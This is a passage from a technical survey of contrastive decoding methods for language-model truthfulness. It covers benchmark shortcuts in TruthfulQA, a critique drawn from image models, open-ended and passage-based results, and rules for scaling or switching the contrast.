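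A language model can learn to answer even more of the questions correctly from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on half of the two-option questions, showing it only the answers, and it got 83% of the other half right. Some of that accuracy probably comes from knowledge, since an answer that says a spirit will escape from the glass is doubtful even without the question.

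Switching to another benchmark wouldn't necessarily help. The same procedure scored 87% on HellaSwag, where Jiang and colleagues' misleading prompt had raised the score by almost 3 points. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that could use such shortcuts doesn't always use them when it also sees the question.

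### Could the incorrect framing reward these cues?

The method could favor answers that open with "No" or "Nothing", whether they are true or false. Suppose that a model asked for a wrong answer tends to affirm whatever the question suggests, which is a sensible way to comply. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, it says that something dramatic happens. Answers that open with "No" or "Nothing" then become less likely under that prompt. If they become nine times less likely, then at β = 0.5 each one's score rises by ln 9 / 2 = 1.10, which is equivalent to tripling its probability.

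To estimate how much this could raise accuracy in the two-option version, suppose the bonus is large enough that the model always picks the answer that opens with a negation when only one does. True answers open with a negation 25% of the time and false ones 6%, so pairs where only the true answer does outnumber pairs where only the false one does by 19% of all pairs. If the model previously got half of each kind right, its accuracy rises by half of 19, or 9.5 points.

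This calculated gain is about as large as the one Bi and colleagues got on Llama 2 and Qwen, and it requires no knowledge of the subjects of the questions, such as mirrors. But the calculation assumes an extreme case. A real bonus would decide fewer pairs, and in the original MC1 the best answer has to beat several false ones.

The examples in DFHP fit this pattern. For each of six questions, the paper prints the answer from the correct framing alone and the answer from the contrast, and all six contrast answers deny something or decline to answer. When the question is what happens if you walk under a ladder, the answer changes from bad luck to "nothing happens". The contrast also produces "nothing happens" for walking into a wardrobe. Two other contrast answers are that bears wear nothing when they fight and that there are no cats that aren't cats. For the last two questions, about a future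 election and local crime rates, the contrast answer is "no comment".

The new answers are also better than the ones they replaced. It is hard to tell from TruthfulQA why a method works, because a model that has more knowledge will often give the same answer as one that has only become more dismissive. Distinguishing between them requires questions to which the surprising answer is true.

There is no obvious reason for FACTOR's true statements to contain more negations than its altered ones, so the gains on news probably don't come from favoring negations. But InstructGPT wrote the false versions, while the true ones come from published text, so a contrast that penalized machine-written phrasing would also score well. Nobody seems to have audited FACTOR for this in the way that Namjoo and colleagues audited TruthfulQA and 13 other benchmarks.

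Their audit also raises a doubt about subtracting a trained copy. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, and the six features separate true from false almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues trained their most successful copy on 10,000 false answers from HaluEval. The copy may have learned to imitate a style of answer as well as to get facts wrong, and subtracting it would then penalize that style too.

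Better test sets for this purpose now exist. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the imbalance, leaving 476 of the 790. Their classifier does little better than chance on these. Fourteen open models rank in nearly the same order on the reduced set as on the full one, so the reduced set still measures much the same thing.

They also made a set of 131 misconception questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answer has the negation, the hedging and the extra length. A classifier based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and trained on the full TruthfulQA got only 26.7% of these right, far below chance, because it followed the cues. When trained on the cleaned set, it got 45.0%. If self-contrastive decoding kept its gain on the reversed questions, a preference for denial couldn't explain that gain. These sets came out in September 2026, after both DFHP and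 Bi and colleagues' paper.

### The critique from image models

Researchers have found that contrast methods can benefit from a similar bias in models that answer questions about images. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* reports results on POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" where "yes" is correct exactly half of the time. On one part of the benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. Subtracting its predictions for a copy of the image with random noise added raised this to 46.4% and raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%.

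On another part, the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. The same subtraction raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. So the method mostly made the model say "yes" more often, which helped or hurt depending on how often it already did. The noisy image had made the model answer "no" more often, so subtracting the scores it produced with that image shifted its answers toward "yes".

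The paper then reports results for sham methods that have nothing to do with seeing objects better. One changed the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. This rule reached 89.6% on the part where the subtraction had reached 88.6%.

Bendre and colleagues extended the critique to a method much closer to the incorrect framing, which leaves the image unchanged and adds a misleading instruction to the second prompt. For questions that LLaVA had answered "yes", they measured how far the contrast moved the log-odds of that answer. The average shift was −0.17 when the object was absent, and "yes" was therefore wrong, and −0.06 when it was present. These shifts are hardly different, and neither would often change an answer, because the model's typical margin between "yes" and "no" was about 3.2.

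They also replaced the contrast with a single constant, added to the score for "yes" on all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and it beat all three contrast methods. (They picked that constant by its accuracy on the same questions, which gives it an advantage over methods run at a fixed strength.)

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* also tested the misleading-instruction contrast with random sampling, on three models and three sets of questions. In all nine cases, sampling with the plausibility cutoff but no subtraction scored higher than the contrast.

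That second half has little bearing on the TruthfulQA results. When the method only ranks fixed answers, it samples nothing, so the cutoff can't make sampling more conservative.

The first half carries over in modified form. Denials on TruthfulQA are right more often than not, so a method that favors them would look good for the same reason that a method favoring "yes" looked good on part of POPE, even though text scoring has no single answer to favor on every question. The constant-bias control also carries over if you add one constant, chosen on separate questions, to the score of every answer that opens with a negation. You could then see how much of the contrast's gain this reproduces.

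There is some reason to expect the method to work better on text than on images. Bendre and colleagues explain their result by noting that the misled model still sees the image, and its internal state still shows whether the object is there almost as well as before. Both sets of predictions contain that information, so most of it cancels in the subtraction. A request for a wrong answer is supposed to prevent this cancellation. If the model complies, its knowledge makes the true answer less likely under that prompt and more likely under the normal one, so the subtraction adds the two effects together. It is doubtful that small models comply that well, especially on the questions they get wrong.

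The critique may also be too broad for image tasks. In Chen and colleagues' test with five objects to choose from, subtracting a disruptive instruction made LLaVA-1.5 7B more accurate. A general push toward "yes" can't explain that gain, because "yes" wasn't an option. But the same contrast made InstructBLIP less accurate, so a positive result on one model is poor evidence about another.

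## Results on open-ended answers

Published gains are mostly smaller on open-ended answers than on multiple-choice questions, and some of them come from the model declining to answer. In an open-ended answer, the model has to produce the truth one token at a time, without a list of options that includes it. The contrast acts on every token, although most tokens carry no fact.

### One answer, token by token

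In an example from *Decoding by Factual Prompts and Hallucination Prompts Improves Factuality* (DFHP), contrastive decoding changed the answer from "You will have bad luck" to "Nothing happens if you walk under a ladder." The table shows how the second answer forms, using invented probabilities, with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

| Text so far | Next token | Correct framing | Incorrect framing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
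| (start) | You | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.49 |
| (start) | Nothing | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Nothing | happens | 0.95 | 0.90 | only candidate |
| Nothing happens | full stop | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.44 |
| Nothing happens | if | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.22 |

The first step determines whether the answer is true. "You" leads under the correct framing, but its lead is much larger under the incorrect one, so the contrast selects "Nothing". At the second step, the cutoff removes every token except "happens", so the contrast has no effect.

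At the third step, both candidates keep the answer true, but the subtraction picks "if" because that token happened to be less likely under the incorrect framing. This makes the answer longer for a reason unrelated to truth. When the contrast ranks finished answers, an accidental difference like this only shifts an answer's total score. Here it changes which token is added, and that token affects the rest of the answer.

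If the answer had started with "You", it would probably have continued to "You will have", and after that nearly every likely continuation is some kind of luck. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *DeCoRe* that errors tend to "snowball" in this way in longer answers. The incorrect framing has the opposite problem when the text starts with "Nothing happens", because the model is still instructed to answer falsely but has to continue a sentence that is already true. It would rarely have started that way under those instructions, so it is unclear how well its predictions still pick out false tokens.

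Open-ended questions can also have many wrong answers. The ladder question has one famous false answer, but a question about an obscure person's birth year has dozens of ordinary ones. Suppose the model is unsure and spreads its probability over twenty years. A year with probability 0.05 under the correct framing and 0.04 under the incorrect one scores −1.39, while a year with 0.04 and 0.01 scores −0.92. The second year scores higher, but it is just a different guess unless the model's probabilities carry some information about which years are wrong.

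### Longer biographies, slightly more accurate

Bi and colleagues tested the contrast on biographies using FActScore, with the small OpenAI model GPT-4.1-nano as the rater. The table shows the score (the percentage of facts the source supports) and the average number of facts per biography.

| | Score, ordinary | Score, contrast | Facts, ordinary | Facts, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 33.2 | 36.6 | 25.6 | 46.4 |
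| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.2 | 44.5 | 20.8 | 63.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 44.5 | 47.3 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 29.6 | 34.3 | 26.9 | 29.0 |

The score on open-ended answers rose by 3 to 10 points. Three of the models gained much less here than on MC1, where Llama 2 gained 9 points, Llama 3 gained 17 and Qwen gained 8. Mistral gained slightly more on open-ended answers (2.8 points) than on MC1 (2.2 points).

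A model can raise its FActScore by writing less, but these models wrote more, so brevity doesn't explain the gains. Multiplying the averages gives rough counts of true and false statements. On Llama 2, supported facts rose from about 8 to 17 per biography, but unsupported ones also rose, from about 17 to 29, so a reader who mainly wants to avoid false statements would be worse off with the contrast. On Qwen, supported facts rose by about two, and the number of unsupported ones barely changed.

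The Qwen result is also better evidence that the two prompts matter. On the Llama models, DoLa, which subtracts an early layer and uses no prompt about truth, had much of the same effect, scoring 35.6 with 54 facts on Llama 2 and 41.8 with 54 facts on Llama 3. Perhaps almost any subtraction makes these models write longer biographies, or perhaps their ordinary runs used a weaker setup, as the multiple-choice results also suggest. On Qwen, DoLa lowered the score to 26.2, while the two-prompt contrast raised it. But as with TruthfulQA, no run used the honest prompt alone.

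FActScores from different papers are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues reported 63.8 for Llama 2 7B Chat with ordinary decoding, and 66.3 when they subtracted the predictions of a copy trained on falsehoods. Their score with ordinary decoding is almost twice that of Bi and colleagues. A different rater could explain the gap, and so could refusals, which the score excludes. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the model wrote about only 37.5% of the people, and it was probably more accurate about them than it would have been about the rest.

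### Removing the cutoff

Bi and colleagues also tested how much the contrast depends on the plausibility cutoff, which drops unlikely tokens before the subtraction. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, along with passages that contradicted what the model had learned. They counted the outputs that contained either the passage's answer or the one the model had learned.

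| | Contrast without cutoff | Contrast with cutoff | Ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.7% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.8% | 85.5% | 83.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.9% | 91.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.4% | 89.8% | 88.8% |

Without the cutoff, more than two thirds of Llama 2's outputs contained neither the answer from the passage nor the one from memory. This shows whether an output addresses the question at all, but not whether its answer is true, because a false answer from the passage counts as much as a true one from memory.

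Neither this test nor the biography test includes a run with the cutoff alone, the control that Bendre and colleagues used on image captions. The missing control would matter if the models sampled their tokens.

### Running time

Bi and colleagues timed three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that each token took 1.65 to 1.79 times as long with the contrast. The slowdown for a whole answer can be larger, because the contrast can also make the answer longer. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of facts, a Llama 2 biography took about 3.2 times as long as it did without the contrast, and a Llama 3 biography about five times as long. Short answers barely change in length, so their total slowdown is close to the slowdown per token.

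### "I have no comment"

DFHP tested the original LLaMA 7B's written answers to TruthfulQA. One of the paper's authors rated them by hand for truth and informativeness, and counted a refusal as true but not informative.

| LLaMA 7B | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 26.6% | 98.7% | 25.9% |
| Correct framing alone | 33.9% | 96.2% | 30.6% |
| Contrast | 38.9% | 93.1% | 32.4% |

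Subtracting the incorrect framing raised the share of true answers by 5.0 percentage points. But the share that were both true and informative rose by only 1.8 points, or about 15 questions if the test used all 817. The other 3.2 points came from answers that avoided saying anything false by giving no information, and the paper reports that the contrast often produced "I have no comment."

This result is unsurprising given the scoring rule. The incorrect framing in this test used a role and false worked examples, and a model imitating confident falsehoods is unlikely to reply that it has no comment. Suppose that reply has a probability of 0.15 under the correct framing and 0.005 under the incorrect one, while a wrong guess has probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60. At β = 0.5, the refusal scores higher, at 0.75 against −0.44 for the guess. In a chat model that refuses to lie, the subtraction can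 have the opposite effect and replace an admission of ignorance with a guess.

Some of the new refusals are improvements, such as those on a future election and local crime rates, because the model couldn't have known the answers. The share of informative answers that were true also rose, from 31.8% to 34.8%. The contrast may have made the model more accurate, or made it decline some questions it would have got wrong.

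Refusals can heavily distort these scores in newer chat models. Gema and colleagues subtract the predictions of a copy of the model in which they have switched off the attention heads that retrieve information from earlier text. In their tests with ordinary decoding, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 43.9% of the TruthfulQA questions and the 70-billion-parameter version refused 53.1%. The smaller model's truth score was 80.7%, but more than half of that came from refusals, and only 65.5% of the answers it gave were true.

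A truth score can therefore fall even when the answers a model gives are no less accurate. One version of Gema and colleagues' method adjusts the contrast strength according to the model's uncertainty. It lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to 38.7% and its truth score to 79.0%, but the share of true answers among those the model did give rose slightly, to 65.9%.

Requiring answers to be informative as well should solve the problem, but only if the rater is reliable. Gema and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models as judges for this test. The 70-billion-parameter Llama answered only 46.9% of the questions, yet the judge rated 77.7% of its replies as informative. At least 30% of all replies must therefore have been refusals that the judge counted as informative. Some of these may have gone on to say something useful, but a plain "I have no comment" is not informative.

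The effect is large enough to make a method look successful. Another version subtracted the smaller Llama 3, again with its retrieval heads off, from the 70-billion-parameter model. The share of replies that were true and informative rose from 66.5% to 78.2%, but nearly all of that gain came from refusals. With refusals excluded, true and informative answers rose from 34.9% to 35.3% of all replies.

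### Reasoning in steps

DFHP also ran tests on two sets of questions that the model answers after writing out its reasoning. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps, and GSM8K has grade-school math problems.

| | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, correct framing alone | 60.4 | 10.5 |
| LLaMA 7B, incorrect framing alone | 54.1 | 0.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, contrast | 62.1 | 12.0 |
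| LLaMA 13B, correct framing alone | 62.6 | 15.6 |
| LLaMA 13B, contrast | 66.6 | 15.5 |

Self-contrastive decoding raises StrategyQA scores by 2 to 4 points but barely raises GSM8K scores. With the prompt that asks for wrong answers, LLaMA 7B scored 54 on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, which is close to guessing. It would have scored about 40 if it had reversed its usual answers as asked. Subtracting this prompt's scores therefore probably removed some signs of poor reasoning more than it removed deliberate falsehoods.

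This fits older results from contrasts between a large and a small model. In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) subtracted a 1.5-billion-parameter model from LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They also tried subtracting the same large model prompted with wrong worked examples, which they had collected from the 7-billion-parameter model's mistakes. The table shows scores on GSM8K. The contrast strength in the two-model test corresponds to β = 1/3.

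| Model that answers | Ordinary decoding | Subtract wrong examples | Subtract small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 10.7 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | 17.4 | 17.5 | 22.7 |
| LLaMA 30B | 35.3 | 36.9 | 43.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 51.0 | 52.0 | 56.8 |

Subtracting the wrong examples raised the score by 0.7 points on the 7-billion-parameter model and by 0.1 on the 13-billion-parameter one. DFHP used different prompts on the same two sizes and gained 1.5 points on the smaller model but lost 0.1 on the larger. In both papers, a wrong-answer prompt added very little to these models' arithmetic.

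One likely reason is that wrong examples didn't weaken the model much. With wrong examples alone, the 65-billion-parameter model still scored 41.3, compared with 51.2 with correct examples and 13.5 with examples that showed no reasoning. Apparently the model learned from the wrong examples to work in steps, and often got the steps right. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that a prompt that weakened the model more might work better.

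They also tested the cutoff alone, a control missing from the biography test. It beat plain sampling when they sampled one solution per problem, but gave no benefit when they sampled many and took the most common answer. The full contrast still helped in that setting, raising the 65-billion-parameter model's score from 68.0 to 74.0 with 20 samples. So subtraction can help with text in a way that the cutoff can't explain, at least when the subtracted scores come from a small model.

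The gains depended on written reasoning. When O'Brien and Lewis took the steps out of the worked examples, the contrast no longer gave a consistent improvement. They also found that the contrast reduced copying from the question. In a check of 100 problems, it reduced missing steps from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21, but increased arithmetic errors from 4 to 8. The sample is too small for any of these differences to be strong evidence.

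### Recalling single facts

The same contrast slightly harmed factual recall. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 72.2 to 69.9 on TriviaQA and from 60.0 to 57.8 on OpenBookQA, the school science set. O'Brien and Lewis suspected that TriviaQA's answer key was faulty, so they checked by hand 100 answers marked wrong from each run. Almost half were right. Correcting for this raised the estimated scores to 85.8 without the contrast and 83.7 with it, which still left a loss of about two points.

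I suspect small models make reasoning errors, such as copying the question, more often than large ones, so subtracting a small model's scores helps. But a small model may also give a high score to a well-known fact, and then the subtraction counts against the right answer.

Gema and colleagues repeated this kind of contrast with newer chat models, subtracting Llama 3 8B Instruct from the 70-billion-parameter version. On TruthfulQA, MC1 rose from 49.6 to 57.8. On three sets of short factual questions, the scores fell:

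| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Ordinary decoding | Subtract the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| PopQA, on obscure people and things | 40.6 | 37.0 |
| Natural Questions, no passage | 40.1 | 36.2 |

A method can therefore gain 8 points on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions while making a model worse at recalling facts. Self-contrastive decoding uses one model and two prompts, so it may not share this weakness, but TruthfulQA results alone can't rule the weakness out. When Gema and colleagues instead subtracted the predictions a model makes with its retrieval heads switched off, all three scores stayed within half a point of ordinary decoding at both model sizes.

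*Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) comes closest to an outside test of a two-prompt contrast on short factual answers. It compares its own method with Instructive Decoding, from Kim and colleagues, which subtracts the predictions under a "noisy" instruction that need not ask for wrong answers. Another language model judged each answer for truth and informativeness. The table shows the change from greedy decoding, in points, in the share of answers judged true multiplied by the share judged informative. WikiQA has factual questions based on Wikipedia, and Alpaca has general instructions.

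| | TruthfulQA | WikiQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | −3.6 | −0.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +3.5 | +1.0 | +3.5 |

Only Gemma improved on all three sets. The Qwen 7B model gained on TruthfulQA and lost on WikiQA, so results again differed between questions about misconceptions and questions about plain facts. The changes are small, since 1.7 points on the 417 TruthfulQA test questions is about seven answers. In tests on dialogue and summaries, the method increased the rate of made-up content in seven of eight cases. Nguyen and colleagues were promoting their own method and may not have tuned this one carefully. Even so, the results give little reason to expect a gain on ordinary factual questions.

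### Models that reason at length

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and contrast methods seem to help them with mathematics. In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on four sets of competition problems. At tokens where the model's confidence was low, they subtracted its predictions for a copy of the text with the most confident tokens replaced by meaningless placeholders. Averaged over eight runs, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.0 points in every case. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 73.8% to 78.8% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American high-school competition.

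*Less is More* (2025) also changes predictions only at uncertain tokens, but it is closer to self-contrastive decoding because it subtracts predictions made under a negative prompt. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, it beat ordinary sampling in 10 of 12 combinations of model and problem set, though the 4-billion-parameter model lost almost three points on one problem set. Both methods use the form of the rule with γ, which can make sampling less random at the tokens it changes. Some of the gain over ordinary sampling may come from this reduced randomness alone.

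Neither test includes factual questions, and nobody seems to have published a test of the correct and incorrect framings on a reasoning model's factual answers. The framings may not add much there, because both prompts have to continue the same reasoning. If that reasoning concludes that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the model will almost certainly answer "Canberra" under the correct framing, so the contrast has nothing to correct. If it concludes that the capital is Sydney, the cutoff will probably remove "Canberra" before the subtraction. The contrast would have to act earlier, where the reasoning goes wrong, but a request for a false final answer may have little effect on the predictions at that point.

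In all these tests, the researchers had the weights of the models they contrasted, so they could read every token's probability at every step. A commercial service that returns only text can't support the method. One that returns the probabilities of the few most likely tokens supports it in part, since those usually include every token that passes the cutoff. But the method also needs those tokens' probabilities under the prompt that asks for wrong answers, and the tokens that matter most are unlikely under that prompt, so a short list may omit them. Ranking a fixed set of answers is easier if the service returns the probability of any text the user supplies.

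## Correct answers overturned by the contrast, and rules for when to apply it

A benchmark score shows only the net effect of the contrast. A repair is a wrong answer that the contrast makes right, and a breakage is a right answer that it makes wrong. This invented example has 100 questions:

| | Right with the contrast | Wrong with the contrast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with ordinary decoding | 55 | 5 | 60 |
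| Wrong with ordinary decoding | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

The contrast corrects 8 of the 40 wrong answers (20%) but overturns 5 of the 60 right ones (8.3%), so accuracy rises by 3 points.

With accuracy $a$ under ordinary decoding, repair rate $r$ and breakage rate $b$, the change in accuracy is $(1-a)r - ab$. This is positive only if

$$a < \frac{r}{r+b}$$

With the rates in the table, the limit is about 71%. A model that was already right 80% of the time would lose 2.7 points at the same rates, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to overturn.

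The TruthfulQA results from Bi and colleagues and from *Decoding by Factual Prompts and Hallucination Prompts Improves Factuality* are net scores, so they don't show how many right answers the contrast made wrong. The best recent counts of such answers come from questions supplied with a passage.

### Contrasting answers with and without a passage

Most of this work builds on context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*. CAD runs the same model twice, once on a question with a passage and once on the question alone, then subtracts the second set of predictions from the first. In their example, the passage lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that Argentina has won two. The passage makes "three" much more likely, so the subtraction favors that answer.

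The right answer in these tests is the one in the passage, even if the passage is false. A common test set, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in each passage with another name, date or place. On NQ-Swap, CAD raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 9.6 to 37.7. But with the original passages, it lowered the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5's score from 85.5 to 82.5. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5 having been trained on those questions.

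The loss can be much larger. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 answer 500 questions and edited the passages to agree with its answers. Greedy decoding then gave the passage's answer 88.2% of the time, while CAD gave it 64.0% of the time. On passages that contradicted the model, CAD raised the rate from 51.6% to 79.6%.

CAD can overturn a correct answer because the model would already give it without the passage. One test question asks who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, and the passage includes "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama 3.1 8B answered "Rashida Jones" with ordinary sampling and "Zooey Rice" with CAD. Suppose the actress's name has a probability of 0.85 with the passage and 0.70 without it, and the character's name has 0.10 and 0.001. At β = 0.5, the actress scores 0.02 and the character 1.15. The character scores higher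 because the passage makes her name a hundred times as likely, while the actress's name was already too likely to increase that much.

### How many right answers the contrast breaks

*Accept or Repair*, from Lee and colleagues, applies several contrasts to the same answers and counts how many wrong answers each one repairs and how many correct answers it breaks. It uses Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Two of the test sets, NQ-Swap and FaithEval, have counterfactual passages. FaithEval is a multiple-choice test whose passages support a false option. The other three sets have ordinary passages: the original NQ-Swap passages, SQuAD, and HotpotQA, which mixes relevant paragraphs with irrelevant ones. Each set has 724 to 800 test questions.

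One contrast is Instructive Decoding, which Kim and colleagues introduced for following unfamiliar instructions. Here the subtracted prompt keeps the passage and reads "Answer the question using your own knowledge and ignore the passage." This works much like the incorrect framing when the passage is counterfactual, because the remembered answer then counts as wrong, but with an ordinary passage the remembered answer is usually right.

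The table gives repairs as a share of wrong answers on counterfactual passages, and breakages as a share of right answers on ordinary passages. The last two columns show the change in average score, in points.

| What the subtracted prompt changes | Repaired | Broken | Counterfactual score | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage (CAD) | 22.0% | 12.2% | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| An unrelated passage | 17.6% | 9.7% | +5.8 | −0.3 |
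| An instruction to ignore the passage (Instructive Decoding) | 19.2% | 8.7% | +5.8 | 0.0 |

Instructive Decoding left the average score on ordinary passages unchanged but made 8.7% of the right answers wrong. Some answers would have changed anyway because the models sampled their tokens, but drawing a second sample with ordinary decoding made only 2.7% wrong. With greedy decoding on four models, the score on ordinary passages fell by 3.4 points with CAD and by 1.0 with Instructive Decoding.

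Some of these answers were only reworded, but they count as broken because the scoring requires an exact match with a reference answer. A second paper reports the same runs under a looser test that accepts an answer if it shares enough words with the reference. By that test, CAD broke 7.1% of correct answers and Instructive Decoding broke 5.3%. These runs used no plausibility cutoff before the subtraction, so the rates may be higher than in methods that use one.

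Among correct answers that appeared in the passage, CAD overturned 15.1% of those the model could also give without the passage and 11.5% of the others. Instructive Decoding showed the opposite pattern, overturning 7.1% and 9.1%, respectively. These results fit the Rashida Jones example and suggest that changing only the instruction is safer when the model can answer correctly without the passage.

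### Keeping answers that appear in the passage

The remedy in *Accept or Repair* is to check the ordinary answer before contrasting anything. For short written answers, it works like this:

1. Sample an ordinary answer and look for it in the passage, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles.
2. If the passage contains the answer, keep it.
3. Otherwise, sample an answer without the passage, to find out what the model would say from memory.
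4. Generate a replacement with CAD. If it appears in the passage, return it. If not, try Instructive Decoding.
5. If neither replacement appears in the passage, return the first one that doesn't repeat the remembered answer. If both repeat it, keep the original answer.

One passage states that the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team has the two longest winning streaks, the longer of which is 111 games. When asked how many games in a row the team has won, Qwen3 8B answered "111", and CAD changed this to "two". The check keeps "111" because that answer appears in the passage.

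Across the six models, this procedure made 4 of 24,639 right answers wrong on ordinary passages. It corrected 31.2% of the wrong answers on counterfactual passages, more than any of the contrasts did alone. Scores rose by 12.5 points on counterfactual passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones. When Instructive Decoding was the only source of replacement answers, adding the check raised its score on ordinary passages by 2.1 points and barely changed its score on counterfactual ones.

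Much of the improvement comes from the check and the rule against remembered answers, without any contrast. The average of the two groups' scores rose from 67.5 with ordinary sampling to 74.9 with the full procedure. When ordinary samples replaced the contrastive repairs, the average was 71.0, almost half of the gain. When the replacements came from a prompt that firmly instructed the model to follow the passage, the average was 71.9.

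### Separating the instruction from the passage

CAD removes the passage and also changes the instruction that mentions it. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured the effects of the passage and the instruction separately with the same six models. They used 200 NQ-Swap questions, each once with its swapped passage and once with its original. They replaced either the instruction with its opposite or the passage with an unrelated one, and recorded how far the log-probability of the model's sampled tokens fell. The median effect of replacing the passage was 22 times as large as that of replacing the instruction.

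The instruction had a larger effect when the passage and the model's memory disagreed. Its median effect was 0.37 on the swapped passages and 0.15 on the original ones, a drop of 59%, while the passage's effect dropped by 31%. This helps explain why Instructive Decoding does less damage on ordinary passages. When both instructions lead to the same answer, the two sets of predictions are similar, so subtracting one from the other changes little.

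Their method therefore uses two contrasts, each with its own strength:

$$\log p + \gamma_D(\log p - \log p_D) + \gamma_E(\log p - \log p_E)$$

Here $p$ comes from the full prompt, $p_D$ from the prompt with the opposite instruction and $p_E$ from the prompt with the unrelated passage. The values $\gamma_D = 1$ and $\gamma_E = 0.5$ were chosen on separate questions. By the looser test, the method made 3.7% of right answers wrong on ordinary passages, compared with 5.3% for Instructive Decoding and 7.1% for CAD. It corrected 22.1% of wrong answers on counterfactual passages, compared with 21.5% for Instructive Decoding and 26.0% for CAD. Scores rose by 7.2 points on counterfactual passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but generating an answer took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling.

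An average over models can hide losses, just as a net score can. Instructive Decoding lowered the score on ordinary passages from 79.7 to 75.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and raised it from 63.7 to 69.8 for Mistral 7B. Lee, Park and Lim note that Mistral often answers in full sentences and that every contrast shortens these answers, which raises a score based on word overlap. Instructive Decoding's average change on ordinary passages is zero with Mistral included, but a loss of 1.3 points without it.

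The two papers share authors, models and many of the same runs, so they are not independent confirmation of these breakage rates.

### Rules that scale or switch the contrast

Other methods decide at each token how strongly to contrast, or whether to do it at all.

**Scaling by disagreement.** Wang and colleagues set γ at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is the mean of their distances from their average. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under one prompt and 0.8 and 0.2 under the other, the divergence is about 0.01, so the contrast is nearly off. If the second prompt gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the divergence is 0.53.

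Scaling the contrast avoids most of the damage but gives up much of the benefit. Accuracy was 86.4% on the passages edited to agree with Llama 3 70B, close to greedy decoding's 88.2%, but 62.8% on the contradictory passages, far below CAD's 79.6%. On Llama 3 8B, the scaled contrast beat greedy decoding on average over six test sets, but only because of NQ-Swap. On the other five, greedy decoding averaged 62.9, the scaled contrast 62.6, and CAD with its strength tuned for each set 59.2.

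**Switching by entropy.** A method called COIECD tests each token against a limit based on the entropy of the model's predictions. A token that breaks the limit counts as a sign of conflict and gets the usual CAD score. Any other token gets

$$\log p_{\text{without}} + \gamma(\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}})$$

where the subscripts refer to the passage. At γ = 1, this is simply $\log p_{\text{with}}$, so the rule switches between CAD and ordinary decoding. At γ = 2, it equals CAD with a γ of 1, so the contrast is never off. Lee and colleagues selected γ = 2 for their comparison, which explains why COIECD's results there are almost the same as CAD's. Gema and colleagues also use entropy, but to scale the strength of their contrast.

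The simplest confidence-based rule, which Tang and colleagues use for mathematics, applies the contrast only when the model's confidence in the next token is below a threshold. Another rule, ConfCD, compares the top token's probability with and without the passage. If the probability is higher with the passage, γ equals that probability. Otherwise, γ is one minus the top probability without the passage. For example, top probabilities of 0.9 with the passage and 0.6 without it give a γ of 0.9, while 0.5 and 0.8 give a γ of 0.2. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 70B, ConfCD raised the NQ-Swap score from 55.7 to 79.3 but lowered the TriviaQA score from 90.2 to 81.0.

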